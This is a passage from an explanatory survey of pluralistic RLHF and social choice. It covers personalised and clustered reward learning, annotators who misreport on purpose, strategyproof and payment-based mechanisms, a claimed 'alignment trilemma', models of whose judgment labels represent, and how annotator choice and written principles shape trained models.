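where $\phi(y)$ lists $d$ features of an answer, $\psi$ compresses them to $k$ numbers that matter to people, and $\theta_i$ holds the $k$ weights of person $i$. Everyone's comparisons together determine $\psi$, and each person's own comparisons determine $\theta_i$.

Suppose $N$ people make $n$ comparisons each and $\psi$ is linear. Up to constants and logarithms, each person's policy then falls short of the best by at most

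$$\sqrt{\frac{k^2}{n}\Big(1+\frac{d}{N}\Big)+\frac{k}{n}}.$$

With 4,096 features, $k = 10$ and 10,000 people, this is about $\sqrt{150/n}$. Learning each reward function separately would give about $\sqrt{4096/n}$, so sharing reduces the comparisons needed per person about 27-fold. Reducing the expression to 0.1 still takes roughly 15,000 comparisons per person. Park and colleagues also proved that no method can achieve a better rate than $\sqrt{k/n}$, however many other people contribute. Even at that rate, reaching 0.1 takes about 1,000 comparisons per person. A new user can reuse the learned $\psi$ and has to supply only enough comparisons to estimate ten weights.

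The proof assumes that people's weights vary about equally in all $k$ directions, which may fail for the people personalisation is meant to help. With $k = 10$, each direction should account for roughly a tenth of the total variation. If one person in a hundred cares about some aspect of an answer and nobody else does, there is only about a tenth as much data on that aspect as the proof needs. The shared representation may then leave that aspect out, and no choice of weights can restore it.

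Sorting people into $K$ clusters and learning one policy for each takes less data than learning a policy for every person. Suppose 70 people prefer the longer of two answers 85% of the time and another 30 prefer it 35% of the time, for an overall rate of 70%. Each person makes ten comparisons. A pooled estimate is wrong by 15 points for the 70 and 35 points for the 30, and more data would not fix this. Separate estimates are right on average, but with only ten comparisons each they typically miss by 11 points for the 70 and 15 for the 30. Pooling within two correct clusters would reduce these errors to about 1 and 3 points. However, even if both groups' rates were known, an algorithm would put about 5% of the 70 and 3% of the 30 into the wrong cluster.

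With five comparisons per person instead of ten, pooling becomes slightly more accurate than separate estimates for the 70 but remains much less accurate for the 30. A developer who chooses between the two by average error may therefore choose the method that suits the majority.

Park and colleagues' bound for clusters contains the same trade-off. Ignoring logarithms and smaller terms, the average shortfall is at most of the order

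$$\Big(\frac{kK}{n} + b_K^2\Big)^{1/4},$$

where $b_K$ measures how much people differ from the rest of their cluster. More clusters increase the first term and reduce the second. Because of the fourth root, halving the shortfall takes 16 times as many comparisons per person, even if the clusters fit perfectly.

According to the 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues, later methods also place users in a shared space with few dimensions. Some describe each user by a few hidden numbers, others by a weighting of common reward components. Both kinds estimate these values from a handful of comparisons. Halpern and colleagues warn that a system adapted to each user may narrow what people read and reinforce the views they already hold. This is one reason the 2025 paper on calibrated rewards favours a small number of policies over one for each person.

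### Unknown groups and shared answers

When the groups are unknown, a 50-50 split may come from two opposed camps or from people who don't care, and single anonymous votes cannot show which. If the camps are opposed, any answer leaves half of the population badly off, while if people don't care, the choice hardly matters. If utilities are linear in known features, two comparisons per person are enough to tell these cases apart, and *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* shows that a single comparison is enough if people also say how much better the preferred answer is. The developer can then take inequality into account or choose a few answers that represent the population. But the developer still doesn't know which answer a new user wants, so the best option may be to show both answers and let the user choose.

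Some decisions have to be the same for everyone, such as the wording of a public summary or a rule about which requests to refuse. Even if the developer chooses at random, the choice is made only once, and one group loses completely. A compromise is often the only way to give both groups something. Suppose C is worth $c$ to everyone instead of 0.6. C has higher average welfare than A only if $c$ is above 0.7, but under maximin it ranks above every mixture of A and B if $c$ is above 0.5. When $c$ is between 0.5 and 0.7, the developer has to decide whether 30 people's gain justifies a larger total loss for the other 70.

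The votes may not show how good the compromise, C, is. If people always pick the answer they prefer, A beats C by 70 to 30 whether C is worth 0.01 or 0.99 to everyone. Graded comparisons would also help here. Halpern and colleagues' 2025 paper suggests that on highly contested questions, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than copying the population's split. It adds that a seemingly neutral answer can hide bias in how it frames the question.

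## Annotators who misreport on purpose

Graded comparisons would show how strongly people feel, but anyone who knows that strength counts has a reason to overstate it. Suppose 100 annotators rate how much better A is than B on a scale from −1 to 1, and the system gives the answer that the average rating favors. For 70 of them, A is better by 0.2, and for the other 30, B is better by 0.45. The ratings favoring A add up to 14 and those favoring B to 13.5, so A wins. If one of the 30 reports that B is better by 1, the ratings favoring B add up to 14.05 and B wins. That annotator gains 0.45, while the other 99 have a net loss of 0.95.

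If everyone exaggerates, all ratings end up at 1 or −1, and the average becomes a majority vote. In the divided population, where 80% of people gain a little from A and 20% lose a lot, A would win even though B is better on average. The developer collected ratings to learn how much each person gains or loses, and the exaggerated ratings would no longer contain that information.

### Strategyproofness

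A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write this as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U_i\big(\pi(D_i^{*}, D_{-i})\big)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[U_i\big(\pi(\tilde D_i, D_{-i})\big)\big],$$

where $U_i(\pi)$ is annotator $i$'s expected utility from policy $\pi$, $D_i^{*}$ are the labels that $i$ gives when choosing by the Bradley–Terry formula with their true utilities, $\tilde D_i$ are the labels for any other utilities, and $D_{-i}$ are everyone else's labels. If the gain from misreporting is at most $\varepsilon$, the method is $\varepsilon$-strategyproof.

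By this definition, an annotator who would honestly pick A 70% of the time but picks it every time is exaggerating. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, proved that exaggerating benefits the annotator under standard training, and that exaggerating more always benefits them more. They assume linear utilities and a system that reproduces the fitted choice probabilities on the same questions that annotators judged. With 100 annotators, this annotator's exaggeration makes the system pick A 0.3 percentage points more often. An annotator who always picks A because they prefer it and make no mistakes has the same effect unintentionally.

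Wojtowicz and colleagues show that standard training is strategyproof if all annotators always pick the answer they prefer, since they then have no way to exaggerate their preferences. Each annotator has a fixed share of influence on each question and can only use it for one answer or the other. When those shares are the same on every question, the system behaves as if it drew an annotator at random each time and followed that person's choice, a rule called random dictatorship.

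This result does not hold for a policy that chooses among more than two answers and concentrates on the highest-scoring one. In the example with five voters and three colours, red comes first with 7 wins to blue's 6. Blue's three supporters all prefer red to green. If one of them claims to prefer green to red, red drops to 6 wins and the policy names red and blue equally often. An and Du credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with observing that Borda gives annotators an incentive to misreport, and conclude that collecting data becomes a problem of designing rules that withstand manipulation.

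### How one annotator can ruin the result

Annotators can also manipulate methods that model each of them separately. In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, two annotators judge answers with two features, which we can call helpfulness and brevity. The first annotator values only helpfulness and the second only brevity. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 on helpfulness and 0 on brevity, so answer A has the higher average utility, at 0.5 against 0.375. But if the first annotator claims to dislike brevity as much as the second likes it, their reports on brevity cancel out, and a method that maximises average utility chooses answer B. This raises the first annotator's utility from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the second's from 0.5 to 0.

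Under maximin training, annotators can gain by pretending to be the worst off. Suppose the second annotator instead gives both features a weight of one half. Maximin then chooses A, which gives both annotators 0.5, because B would give the second only 0.375. If the first annotator pretends to have the same dislike of brevity, A appears to give them nothing, so maximin switches to B.

A single annotator who misreports can eliminate almost all of the average welfare. Suppose 99 of 100 annotators value A at about 0.01 and B at 0, while the last values B at 0.01 and A at 0. B also has a large amount of a third feature that nobody cares about. The last annotator claims to care about this feature as strongly as the method allows, which adds about 1 to B's total. B's total now just exceeds the other 99 annotators' combined utility for A, so the method chooses B and average welfare falls about 100-fold.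 This happens because one person can claim as much utility as all the others have together. If each of the 99 valued A at 1, a single annotator with the same limit could not change the result.

### The price of ruling out manipulation

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with $k$ annotators and unlimited data, every strategyproof method loses at least a share

$$\frac{k-1}{k}$$

of the best achievable average welfare in the worst case. With 100 annotators, that is 99%.

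The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If a deterministic rule can produce at least three outcomes and no voter can gain by misreporting, the same voter always decides the outcome. That voter may slightly prefer an answer that is worthless to everyone else.

Randomness does not remove the problem. A strategyproof random rule must be a mixture of rules that follow one fixed voter and rules that choose between two fixed answers. Suppose each of 100 annotators has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and everyone values the same compromise at 0.99. Following a random annotator gives an average welfare of about 0.01, while the compromise gives 0.99. A rule that chooses between two fixed answers will usually miss the compromise if it could be any of many answers.

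This worst case requires every annotator to have a different favourite. If 70 annotators value only A and 30 value only B, each at 1, choosing a random annotator's favourite gives an average value of 0.58. With only these two answers, a majority vote is also strategyproof, because voting against one's own preference can never help, and it gives an average of 0.70.

Wojtowicz and colleagues found that the loss from random dictatorship has no upper limit, even under their more restrictive assumptions. The loss is largest when a few people feel strongly and most weakly prefer the opposite. In the divided population, following a random annotator chooses A 80% of the time, which is worse on average than tossing a coin. On real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, the loss was limited, and smaller where people agreed more.

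Another option is to accept some manipulation and limit what it can achieve. Kim et al. show that under their proportional method, a group does best to name its true favourite, and they bound what it can gain by misreporting the rest of its ranking. The gain can still be substantial. If half the population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, the method gives each answer a third of the time. If the first half falsely ranks C above B, B loses every comparison with C, and the method gives A and C half the time each. Their proof measures gain only by how often a group gets its favourite, so it doesn't account for what people lose when the compromise B disappears.

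### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid their impossibility result by restricting the problem. Their method estimates each annotator's weights for the features of an answer, takes the median weight for each feature, and then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result within the margin of error.

Suppose five annotators' weights for length are −1.0, −0.4, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The average is −0.16 and the median is −0.2, so both favour short answers. If the last annotator reports 2 instead of 0.5, the average rises to 0.14 and favours long answers, but the median stays at −0.2. This annotator can move the median only by reporting a weight below −0.2, which makes the median more negative.

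This works for several features only if a policy can adjust each one independently, meaning that the average feature values policies can reach form a box. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum or minimum, depending only on the sign of the median weight. If more of one feature means less of another, the sizes of the weights matter too, and annotators can again gain by lying. For example, suppose three annotators compare the earlier answers A and B, and their weights for helpfulness and brevity are (1.2, 0.55), (1, 1) and (0.5, 0). The medians are 1 and 0.55, so A wins. But the first annotator prefers B and can make it win by reporting a brevity weight of 0. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in a similar way on many prompts.

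Estimation errors also create a small incentive to lie, because they can change the sign of a median. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per annotator, annotator $i$ can gain at most on the order of $\kappa_i\sqrt{d/n}$ by misreporting. The factor $\kappa_i$ is small only if annotator $i$'s comparisons cover every policy that a lie might lead to, whereas guarantees for honest data usually need coverage of only the best policy.

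If annotators are honest, the bound on the loss in average welfare is of the order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

times a coverage factor in the second term. The same bound holds if they follow any strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. Even with ten features and all constants and coverage factors set to 1, getting each term down to 0.1 takes 1,000 annotators who make a billion comparisons each. The actual requirement may be far lower, but the bound cannot show that a realistic dataset is large enough.

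The first term also depends on the median approaching the mean as the number of annotators grows. It does if people's weights are spread symmetrically around the mean, but it may not if they are skewed. In the divided population, the median gain from A is 0.195 and the mean is −0.044. The box condition holds because the only feature is whether the answer is A or B, but the median method always gives A, however many annotators there are, even though the mean favors B. The method limits the effect of exaggeration by leaving out how strongly anyone feels, which also leaves out the real strong feelings of a minority.

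### Charging people for their influence

Payments can preserve information about strength of preference. Park and colleagues let annotators report a probability for each answer instead of picking one, and show that one person can easily manipulate some ways of combining these reports. Suppose 99 people give A 20% and B 80%, and one person gives A 60% and B 40%. One rule takes the lowest probability that anyone gave each answer and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives A 33%. If the last person instead reports about 87% for A and 13% for B, the result matches that person's true opinion of 60% for A and 40% for B.

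To prevent this, they adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory. The system chooses the combined opinion $\hat P$ with the smallest total distance $d$ from all the reports $P_j$, and charges annotator $i$ for the harm their report does to everyone else:

$$c_i = \sum_{j\neq i} d(P_j,\hat P) \;-\; \min_{p}\sum_{j\neq i} d(P_j,p).$$

Under the same principle, the annotator who exaggerated in the opening example would pay 0.95, which is more than the 0.45 they gained. If everyone in that example is honest, nobody pays, because no single person changes the outcome. In general, the charge means each annotator does best when the total benefit to everyone is highest, so honesty is the best strategy whatever the others report. The lower bound on strategyproof methods does not apply here because it assumes there are no payments.

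The proof assumes that annotators care only about how close the result is to their opinion and how much they pay, and that money is worth the same to everyone. In practice, a charge that deters a poor annotator may not deter a rich one. Someone must also have the power to collect the charge. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could collect it through taxes, or a company through deductions from annotators' pay, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

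The mechanism also fails if annotators collude. In the opening example, suppose three of the 30 each claim a full point. B then wins 15.15 to 14, and would still win 14.15 to 14 if any one of them were left out. None of the three changes the outcome alone, so none pays anything.

Other payment schemes address annotators who do not care about the result and would rather not read the answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older methods that reward truthful opinions when nobody can check them, including payment for agreeing with another annotator. Simple agreement payments would be harmful when annotators persistently disagree. If 70% prefer A and 30% prefer B, someone who prefers B would match a random colleague about 30% of the time by voting honestly and about 70% of the time by voting for A. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment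 via Human Feedback*, model effort and truthfulness together. If the same people give feedback repeatedly, a developer can also reward honesty with more influence later. For such schemes, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) requires that annotators benefit from honesty over the whole period and that the average loss per round approaches zero.

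### The alignment trilemma

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, make a broader claim: no RLHF system can represent diverse values, resist perturbations and remain computationally feasible all at once. They define the three properties as follows:

- A policy is $\varepsilon$-representative if the system's estimate of its average value to the population is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth.
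- Training is tractable if the data and computation it needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.
- A policy is $\delta$-robust if, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over a set of perturbations, its average value stays above a chosen minimum. Perturbations include poisoned data, hostile prompts and changes over time.

The paper states that achieving $\varepsilon < 0.01$ and $\delta < 0.001$ for a global population takes at least on the order of $2^{d}$ operations, where $d$ is the number of dimensions that describe the context. For $d = 50$, that is about $10^{15}$ operations.

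The exponential comes from counting perturbations. The goal is to find the policy with the best worst case over all perturbations, and the paper estimates the data needed as the number of perturbations times the number of people, divided by $\varepsilon^2$. If every combination of $d$ yes-or-no features counts as a separate perturbation, there are $2^d$ of them, but the paper does not prove that an algorithm has to examine each one. The paper also states that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard in general, but this does not establish an exponential lower bound either. Its more detailed formula is proportional to $2^d/(\varepsilon^2 n\delta)$. If $n$ is the population size, as it is later in the paper, the bound falls as the population grows, which is the opposite of what the paper argues.

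The definitions do not require such a count. If values run from 0 to 1 and people can report them, a random sample of about 18,400 people is enough to estimate the average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however large the population is. If a policy passes about 3,000 randomly drawn perturbations without a failure, its failure rate is below 0.001 with 95% confidence, however many perturbations exist. Finding a policy that passes may be much harder. Whether one exists depends on the chosen minimum value, and the paper does not give a number for it.

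The first definition also doesn't account for diversity. If people vote 70 to 30 for A, a policy that always gives A counts as perfectly representative as long as the system correctly estimates the policy's average value, even if the 30 who voted against A get nothing.

The paper's description of current practice is only partly accurate. Small, similar groups of annotators are a problem, but the paper says that developers collect 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, whereas InstructGPT's rankings contained at least about 200,000. The paper also estimates how representative and robust current systems are, but acknowledges that it has not tested these estimates. It also notes that its worst-case reasoning may overstate the difficulty. Real perturbations have structure that an algorithm can exploit. With linear rewards, for example, the bounds for an adversary who alters a fraction of the labels grow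 polynomially with the number of features.

Representing minorities still conflicts with resisting manipulation. More computation would not resolve this conflict, because sincere and manipulative votes for B can be identical.

Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* proves a lower bound on communication in a model where people and AI systems must reach approximate agreement on several objectives. Once there are enough participants or objectives, a minimum amount of communication is unavoidable, however much computing power the participants have.

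## Whose judgment the labels should stand for

A proof that training reaches a target doesn't establish that the target is the right one. The right target depends on why the developer consulted annotators. When 70 of 100 annotators prefer answer A and 30 prefer B, the 30 may have misread the company's policy, may have noticed an error that the others missed, or may have a right to be counted even if nobody thinks they are correct.

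### Three reasons to ask annotators

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls these roles extension, evidence and authority.

Under the extension model, annotators stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case. They should answer as the designers would, and the designers may overrule them. Coyne places InstructGPT under this model because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences and preferred annotators who agreed with them. The guarantees against mislabelled comparisons suit the extension model well because they require a known flip rate, which the designers can estimate. They can't infer it from disagreement among annotators, but they can label a sample themselves and count how often annotators differ from them. If the true rate is 30%, 400 comparisons are enough to estimate it to within about 4.5 percentage points with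 95% confidence. The designers owe annotators clear instructions and fair pay, but no influence on the result. This applies to the 70 in the majority as well as the 30 dissenters, since B is the correct label if the designers prefer it.

Under the evidence model, annotators know something that the designers don't. If the question is whether a medication dose is correct, Condorcet's jury theorem applies. When annotators judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. But if each is right only 45% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right only about 16% of the time. The developer should therefore look for expertise, including among the 30 who chose B, because the judgments of a few reliable annotators can be stronger evidence than those of a less reliable majority. If B turns out to be wrong, the developer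 has no obligation to its supporters to make the system answer B 30% of the time.

Annotators' labels can also be evidence of what a community thinks, for example about whether a word is offensive. If annotators split 70 to 30, that split is the finding, and the 30 should be counted accurately. A random sample of 100 people measures their share to within about 9 points. A larger sample is more precise, but it doesn't correct for recruiting the wrong people. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians on whether to keep privileges for Malays and indigenous groups. Nationally, 49% wanted to keep them and 48% wanted equal treatment. But 73% of Malay respondents wanted to keep them and 65% of East Malaysians wanted equal treatment, so annotators from either group alone would suggest a clear national majority that does not exist. Developers must still decide what to do with an accurate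 count, and may well avoid a word that offends 30% of people even if the other 70% don't mind it.

Under the authority model, the annotators' decision binds the developer because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a small legislature, which must be a random or representative sample of the public and whose decisions the developer must have agreed to accept. Each annotator is then owed an equal vote under a fair rule, so the voting axioms and the limits on manipulation matter most under this model. Coyne treats majority rule as the default and notes that it is easier to defend when people who lose one vote can win others. If a panel of 100 splits 70 to 30 on each of 1,000 questions and a different random 30 lose each time, everyone wins about 70% of the votes, but if the same 30 always lose, they never win. Anonymous totals are identical in the two cases, so a developer who appeals to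 a panel's authority has to record who cast which vote.

Coyne recommends separate training data for separate kinds of question. Designers could decide the system's tone, experts could judge medical facts, and a representative panel could decide how to handle political controversies. One of Coyne's examples of a controversy is whether a system should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. This case is awkward for the authority model because a panel might legitimately decide that the system should stay silent, but its vote does not determine who won. Somebody also has to sort questions into kinds and weigh the resulting values against each other. Coyne replies that the same three models apply to that decision, so the designers make it first unless they hand it over as well.

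Mixing the models causes problems that no statistical correction can fix. If the instructions specify only "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answers, as InstructGPT's did, one annotator may apply company policy, another may guess what most people think, and a third may follow personal taste. Their votes then have no common target to recover. Coyne also warns designers not to describe labels as the public's judgment if they selected annotators who agree with them. That would seem to shift responsibility for harmful answers to people who never controlled those answers.

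### Are preferences the right target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are evidence of what matters and should not be the target. People construct preferences from their values and reasons, change them as they learn, and adapt them to what they can get, sometimes under oppressive conditions. They may also be unable to rank two options. A system that satisfies people's preferences as it finds them treats those preferences as fixed and beyond criticism.

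They add that annotators in RLHF mostly judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, rather than report their own preferences. But the proofs of the bounds on average welfare assume that each person's choices follow that person's own utility. An annotator might enjoy answer A but pick B because the instructions ask for the less harmful one. If everyone votes this way, Nash learning's guarantee of 39% of the best average at $\beta = 5$ applies to average ratings of harmlessness rather than to average welfare.

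In one example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Counting these votes is reasonable if the developer wants to know what users would enjoy, but it is a poor way to decide whether the model should write the stories, because the authors who hold the copyright also have a claim. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the copyright holders might get a veto.

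The best-known formal argument for aggregating preferences comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Assume that every person and the AI system rank uncertain outcomes by expected utility, that they share the same beliefs about probabilities, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the system must then maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities,

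$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x).$$

The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because someone who did not know which person they would turn out to be should consider each equally likely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject Harsanyi's assumptions because someone who cannot rank a career against a friendship has no utility function of the required kind, and because comparing utilities between people needs a moral justification that the mathematics does not provide.

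They propose to align each system with standards for its role, which the people it affects would negotiate. An assistant, for instance, should help its user without harming others. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, had already argued that the central task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, rather than the true ones. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, develop this into a view of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They object that "helpful, honest and harmless" gives too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and ignores the need to justify the system's behaviour to them. They hold that the right target is whatever principles a fair process produces. That process has to include people who are neither users nor annotators, such as the copyright holders in the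 example.

Defenders of aggregation, such as Conitzer and colleagues and Halpern and colleagues, reply that anyone who trains one system on conflicting judgments has to aggregate them, and that social choice theory at least makes the rule explicit enough to criticise. Negotiators who disagree also need a rule for reaching a decision. If the rule is unanimity, and each of 100 people independently has a 1% chance of objecting to a proposed standard, the standard has only a 37% chance of passing. Contractualists, who hold that rules must be justifiable to each person, usually count only reasonable objections, but then someone has to judge which ones are reasonable.

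Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that people will agree on a few basic standards more easily than on a ranking of all possible outcomes. Where a system affects only its own users, groups that disagree can use different systems. Where people haven't negotiated standards, developers could use the ones those people would have agreed on. This last proposal is the weakest, because the developer has to guess those standards or have a model predict them, and the people affected cannot correct the result by voting.

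The two sides are closer than they first appear. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept voting rules as tools but object to treating the result as the definition of what is right, and Conitzer and colleagues don't claim that one rule suits every purpose. They still disagree over whether many small gains can outweigh a few large losses. Suppose the 20% who lose from A in the divided population lost 0.7 instead of 1.0. The small gains of the other 80% would then make A better on average by 0.016. But for cases of serious disagreement, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a rule that gives all the weight to the person with the strongest objection, and under that rule B would still be chosen. Contractualists who apply this rule need to know how much each person stands to lose, which is as hard for them to learn from comparisons as it is for utilitarians.

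Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and written constitutions all fail to give morally controversial answers either a sound justification or political legitimacy. Baum and Steingrüber (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, find it inadequate to leave the decision only to the people affected or only to experts in ethics, and propose combining expert judgment and public participation with institutional safeguards.

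### How much these choices change a model

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested whether such decisions make a measurable difference. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and asked each to rate five answers to prompts about gender. They used answers from an uncensored model so that many would be objectionable. Participants scored each answer from 1 to 5 on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers.

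Men rated answers as less toxic than women did. The reported 18% difference is in odds. If a woman had a 50% chance of calling an answer toxic, a comparable man would have a 45% chance. If a liberal had a 50% chance of calling an answer emotionally aware, a comparable conservative would have a 56% chance. If a white participant had a 50% chance of doing so, a comparable Black participant would have a 59% chance. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five measures. People also disagreed a great deal within each group. Agreement on toxicity, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was between 0.33 and 0.44.

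The researchers then fine-tuned seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on equal amounts of feedback from different groups, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results. Models trained on women's feedback scored 0.035 lower on a 0-to-1 toxicity scale than those trained on men's. The share of emotionally aware answers was 4.9 percentage points higher for models trained on liberals' ratings than for those trained on conservatives', and 4.6 points higher for models trained on white participants' ratings than for those trained on Black participants'.

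These results show that the choice of annotators changes a model, but they don't show which group's feedback is better. Conservative and Black participants saw emotional awareness in more of the answers, so they may have a different idea of what it is. GPT-4o-mini judges every model by one standard, so a group whose own standard is closer to that one will appear to train better models. Two experts checked its judgments on 50 answers and agreed with it 85% of the time, but that is little evidence about whether it favors some groups' standards over others.

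In further experiments, Ali and colleagues used everyone's toxicity ratings and varied only how they processed them. The table shows the change in toxicity compared with the model before fine-tuning.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| All ratings, reduced to three points | −0.225 |
| All ratings, reduced to two points | −0.198 |
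| Average rating of each answer | −0.229 |
| Most common rating of each answer | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating of each answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

The table only partly supports the paper's conclusion that disagreement carries useful information and that including more perspectives makes models safer. Averaging also removes disagreement, since ratings of 1 and 5 become a 3, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating. Using the most common rating did poorly for a simpler reason. Each answer had about three raters and five possible ratings, so there was often no single most common rating, and the researchers broke ties at random. This makes the method similar to picking one rater, and the two methods had similar results. Requiring full agreement probably left only about 260 answers to train on. The two-point version also had less data, because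 the researchers dropped neutral ratings. The researchers did not measure whether the trained models reflected minority views in any of these experiments.

The choice of training algorithm had a larger effect than the choice of annotators. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159. Group relative policy optimization, which scores several answers to a prompt and rewards those above the group's average, reduced it by 0.020. That difference of 0.139 is four times the gap between training on women's feedback and training on men's. A developer who recruits a perfectly representative panel could therefore still change the model more through the choice of algorithm, in which the panel has no say.

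### Do written principles settle disagreement?

Some developers give written principles a larger role than individual votes. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic researchers published in 2022, a language model compares answers using a list of principles, so annotators no longer have to. Coyne sees two of the three models in this method. The designers extend their own judgment by choosing the principles, and the language model applies them using what it has absorbed from human writing, which is a kind of evidence about how people understand the words. In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2024 variant, an outside group chosen to represent the public selects the principles instead. This gives the principles a claim to authority, but a language model still interprets them. Anthropic wrote the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 itself, so in Coyne's terms that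 document belongs mainly to the extension model.

People can agree on every principle and still disagree about the answer. Suppose all 100 annotators accept that a system should be helpful and should avoid harm, but in a particular case 70 put helpfulness first and 30 put avoiding harm first. They would endorse the principles unanimously and still split 70 to 30 on the answers. A constitution can settle some of these conflicts by ranking its principles, but people may also disagree about whether an answer is harmful. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) points to findings that principles conflict, or favour neither answer, in a substantial part of preference data. Halpern and colleagues add that choosing the principles is itself a way of aggregating people's views.

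Replacing annotators with a model also hides disagreement. A model that always puts helpfulness first will choose A however often the comparison is repeated. The data then look as if they came from a unanimous population with firm opinions, although 30% of people would choose B. Every method in this field that protects minorities needs some record of their votes, which the model's labels don't contain.

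Written principles have the advantage over a reward model that people outside the company can read them, object to them and compare them with what the system does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also consider them easier to negotiate than the details of training. But general wording is often easy to agree on because it leaves the hard cases open, and whoever applies the principles then decides those cases.

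*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares annotators who apply principles to judges, who also have to interpret general rules and resolve conflicts between them. The paper argues that annotators have too much of this discretion and that nobody examines how they use it. It introduces measures of discretion and applies them to two public datasets, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF, to find which principles annotators put first when principles conflict. A developer who did this for the 70 to 30 vote might learn that both sides read the answers the same way and differ only about which principle matters more. More careful annotators would not resolve that difference, but the people who wrote the principles could address it openly.

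However, checking the text and a fixed set of labelled answers is not enough. Razeghi points out that a model's interpretation of its principles shows in the answers it generates. If these differ from the answers in an audit, the audit can miss cases where the model resolves a conflict badly.
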